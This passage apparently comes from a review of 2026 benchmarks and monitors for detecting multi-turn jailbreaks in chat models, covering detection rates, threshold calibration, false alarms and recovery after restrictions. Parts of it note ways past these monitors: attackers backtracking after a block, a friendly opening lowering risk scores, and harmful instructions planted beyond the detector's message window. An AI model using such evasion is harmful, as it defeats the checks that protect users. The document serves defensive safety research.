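CRA-Net had evidently learned much of the original wording. GPT-4o-mini's perfect scores suggest that the synthetic attacks are obvious to a model that can read the whole conversation, so the benchmark can't rank strong detectors.

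Human-written attacks are harder for some detectors to catch than synthetic ones. Llama Guard 3-1B had an AUROC of 0.996 on the larger synthetic set but only 0.695 on a test with 750 human-written attacks. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic sessions, did better on the same test, reaching 0.919. The harmless chats in this test came from a different collection, so a detector could benefit from differences in style. With the threshold chosen on synthetic data, however, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of the harmless chats.

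Small changes in a threshold can also have large effects. On the larger set, CRA-Net DA flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats in a separate sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. If scores rose by less than 0.02 as chats grew longer, a monitor with no false alarms could start flagging nearly every ordinary chat. CRA-Bench cannot reveal such a rise because all its sessions have the same length.

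Mishra and colleagues report that CRA-Net DA caught every harmful test session at the higher threshold and 90% at the lower one. A higher threshold can't catch more sessions than a lower one, so the 90% is probably the target they set and not a measured result.

CRA-Bench also judges each session by its highest score. A score that jumps to 0.9 at turn 3 and returns to 0.1 at turn 4 counts the same as one that stays at 0.9 to the end. Mishra and colleagues recommend that a monitor require sustained low risk before it clears a restriction, but their benchmark doesn't measure how long the monitor takes to clear it.

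### TurnGate and the earliest harmful reply

Shen and colleagues measure timing more precisely. Their Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) labels the earliest turn at which the pending reply would enable harm, which is the turn their monitor, TurnGate, tries to find. An automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, trying different questions and backtracking when a route failed. After each reply, an evaluator judged whether a capable person would have enough information to cause the harm. The dataset contains 8,000 of these dialogues and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical terms.

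The label depends on the replies as well as the questions. If an assistant answers only in general terms, the same questions may never draw out enough information to cause harm. In the table, an early block stops a harmful dialogue before the labelled turn, and a miss lets the harmful reply through.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues never blocked | Harmful, blocked at the right turn | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, missed |
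|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Labels for individual turns clearly helped. The model trained on whole-dialogue labels missed few attacks, but it blocked 39.1% of harmless dialogues. Reinforcement learning then reduced TurnGate's misses by about 20 percentage points. About 13 of those points were attacks it now blocked early, and only 7 were attacks it now blocked at the right turn, so the monitor became quicker to block as well as more accurate.

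TurnGate still blocked 16.6% of harmless dialogues. Shen and colleagues designed these to resemble attacks, so the rate for ordinary chats is probably lower. The labels could also support a prefix test, in which a tester cuts a harmful dialogue just before the marked turn, adds an ordinary question, and compares the decision with the one made when the same question follows a harmless dialogue.

In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, a block ends the dialogue. They note that their framework could allow the conversation to continue, and in a separate live test they let the attacker back up after a block and try another route. Attacks on TurnGate succeeded 26% of the time with one round of such attempts and just under 68% with five. Giving a harmless user the same chance would come close to testing recovery, but they report only attack success for the live test.

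### One calibrated threshold

A false alarm rate is more useful if the operator can choose it in advance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a single threshold. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the risk score crosses it. To set the threshold, they use n conversations known to be harmless and count how many would set off an alarm at any turn. If that number is k and the target false alarm rate is ε, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which

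(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 harmless conversations and a target of 5%, at most 4 may set off an alarm, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. The added 1s account for the new conversation. If new harmless conversations resemble the 99, the false alarm rate is then at most 5% on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target for nearly every calibration set, but its threshold is less sensitive.

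This calibration counts false alarms per conversation, as the length test does, but an average can hide the effect of length. Suppose 90% of chats are short and 2% of those set off a false alarm, while 10% are long and 32% of those do. The overall rate is 5%, but it rises if users start having longer chats. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that scores may depend systematically on the turn number, and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

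They compared the single threshold with two versions of the e-valuator, a sequential test related to the e-detectors described earlier. The e-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step and uses the results to build up evidence that the output is unsafe. They tested the methods on worked answers to mathematics problems, single replies, and conversations in which human testers tried to get harmful answers. The two approaches caught similar shares of unsafe outputs. The more practical version of the e-valuator did best on the testers' conversations, and the single threshold did best on the single replies.

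The single threshold raised its alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong answers after about half the steps, well before the e-valuators did. Part of that lead may arise because Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all harmful single replies with a scorer trained for the task, but less than 80% when Llama Guard scored the testers' conversations. On mathematics problems, with a false alarm target of about 30%, they caught more than 90% of wrong answers using a dedicated scorer and about 50% using the model's own confidence in its words.

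The published formula sets the alarm to 1 if the score has crossed the threshold at any earlier step, so the alarm latches on. This suits a system that stops a reply or calls a human reviewer, but if the chat continued, the alarm would stay on until it was reset.

Zhang and colleagues calibrate their monitor, Conf-Guard, on attacks instead. They choose the threshold so that the monitor halts at least a set share of attacks before any harmful reply reaches the user, provided new attacks resemble those in the calibration set. The guarantee held in tests with as few as 15 calibration attacks. But a monitor that halted every conversation would also meet this guarantee, so false refusals need to be measured separately.

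When Conf-Guard halted 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of automated attacks succeeded. On two sets based on prompts from human testers, 19.8% and 47.2% of attacks succeeded. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the monitor on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

Updating the underlying model can also invalidate a calibration. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that false alarm rates missed their target after an update. Choosing a new threshold using harmless prompts brought the rates back to 0.96–1.02 times the target. An operator would therefore need to repeat the four tests after each update as well.

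### A detector for long conversations

Some benchmarks have longer chats. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on 14,038 conversations, which had between 2 and 102 user and assistant messages in total, with a median of 8.

Their detector uses two networks. The first turns each message into a short numerical summary separately, which takes less computation than processing the whole conversation at once. The second compares the summaries, taking into account the order of the messages and who wrote them, and can also use individual words from the messages. The detector caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

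Hu and colleagues report no results by conversation length, although their test set would allow it. The set includes 278 harmless conversations written to check whether the detector is biased against long chats, and 268 long attacks with harmful content inserted among harmless messages. A detector could wrongly flag all 278 of those harmless conversations without much effect on the overall false-positive rate, because they make up only 3.4% of the harmless set.

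The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 exchanges. A misread message therefore stops affecting the result once 24 newer ones have arrived, but the detector also drops any harmful instructions planted before the latest 24 messages.

One of their comparisons comes close to testing whether message order matters. They replaced the second network with a plain average of the message summaries, which is the same in any order. The share of attacks caught fell to 75.6%, and false alarms rose to 4.6%. This suggests that relations between messages carry useful evidence. But the change also removed the detector's access to individual words, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

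Hu and colleagues also examined which messages the second network weighted most heavily. In harmless conversations, about 40% of one kind of weight went to the first three messages, while in attacks it was spread more evenly. An attacker might therefore be able to lower the risk estimate with a friendly opening. A prefix test would show whether changing the opening changes the decision, which these weights alone cannot establish.

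### Does any benchmark measure recovery?

None of the 2026 benchmarks for chat monitors discussed here measures recovery after a false alarm. The table compares the main results of five studies with the four tests.

| Study | Prefix | Order | Recovery | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No | No | No, uses the session's highest score | No, all sessions have eight user messages |
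| Shen and colleagues | No | No | No, a block ends the dialogue | No |
| Schirmer and colleagues | No | No | No, the alarm stays on | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly, one classifier with and without earlier turns | No | No, an alarm ends the chat | No |
| Hu and colleagues | No | Partly, one version ignores order | No, one result per conversation | No, despite including long chats |

Other work leaves the same gap. Ma and colleagues tested THRD for mistaken refusals on single prompts, and LoopHarness had no way to clear the latch in its availability test. *TRACE* (2026) describes a defence whose data includes harmless dialogues on subjects that border on harmful. These dialogues could trigger the false alarm that starts a recovery test.

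*Useless but Safe?* comes closest to testing recovery, because its simulated users get more help after the first reply. But it tests the assistant alone, without a monitor that could keep a restriction in place, and it doesn't report how many turns recovery takes.

A low false alarm rate can't replace a recovery test because it measures how often false alarms happen, not how long they last. Suppose three monitors each handle 1,000 harmless sessions of 30 messages, and every false alarm starts at the tenth message.

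| Monitor | Sessions with a false alarm | Messages refused in each | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers at the second harmless message | 1% | 2 | 20 |
| Latches until the session ends | 1% | 21 | 210 |
| Recovers at the second harmless message, but makes more mistakes | 5% | 2 | 100 |

The first two monitors have the same false alarm rate, but the latch refuses more than ten times as many messages. The third has five times as many false alarms as the latch but refuses fewer than half as many messages. Counting alarms also makes a latch look better than it is, because a session that is already restricted can't produce a second alarm.

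*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that stop a robot and reset it when its task seems to be failing. In one case, the resets were worthwhile only if the false alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. The monitor's threshold was meant to give a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. The acceptable rate depends on what an alarm triggers, so a chat monitor that restricts users for a long time needs a lower false alarm rate than one that recovers quickly.

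The driving benchmark *LANTERN* (2026) tests recovery by continuing each run after the hazard has cleared. In one scenario, the car must drive another 30 metres after a pedestrian has crossed. A chat benchmark could likewise continue with harmless messages after a false alarm. It should also send the same harmless messages after a real attack and then repeat the harmful request, to measure how much an attacker gains from quick recovery.
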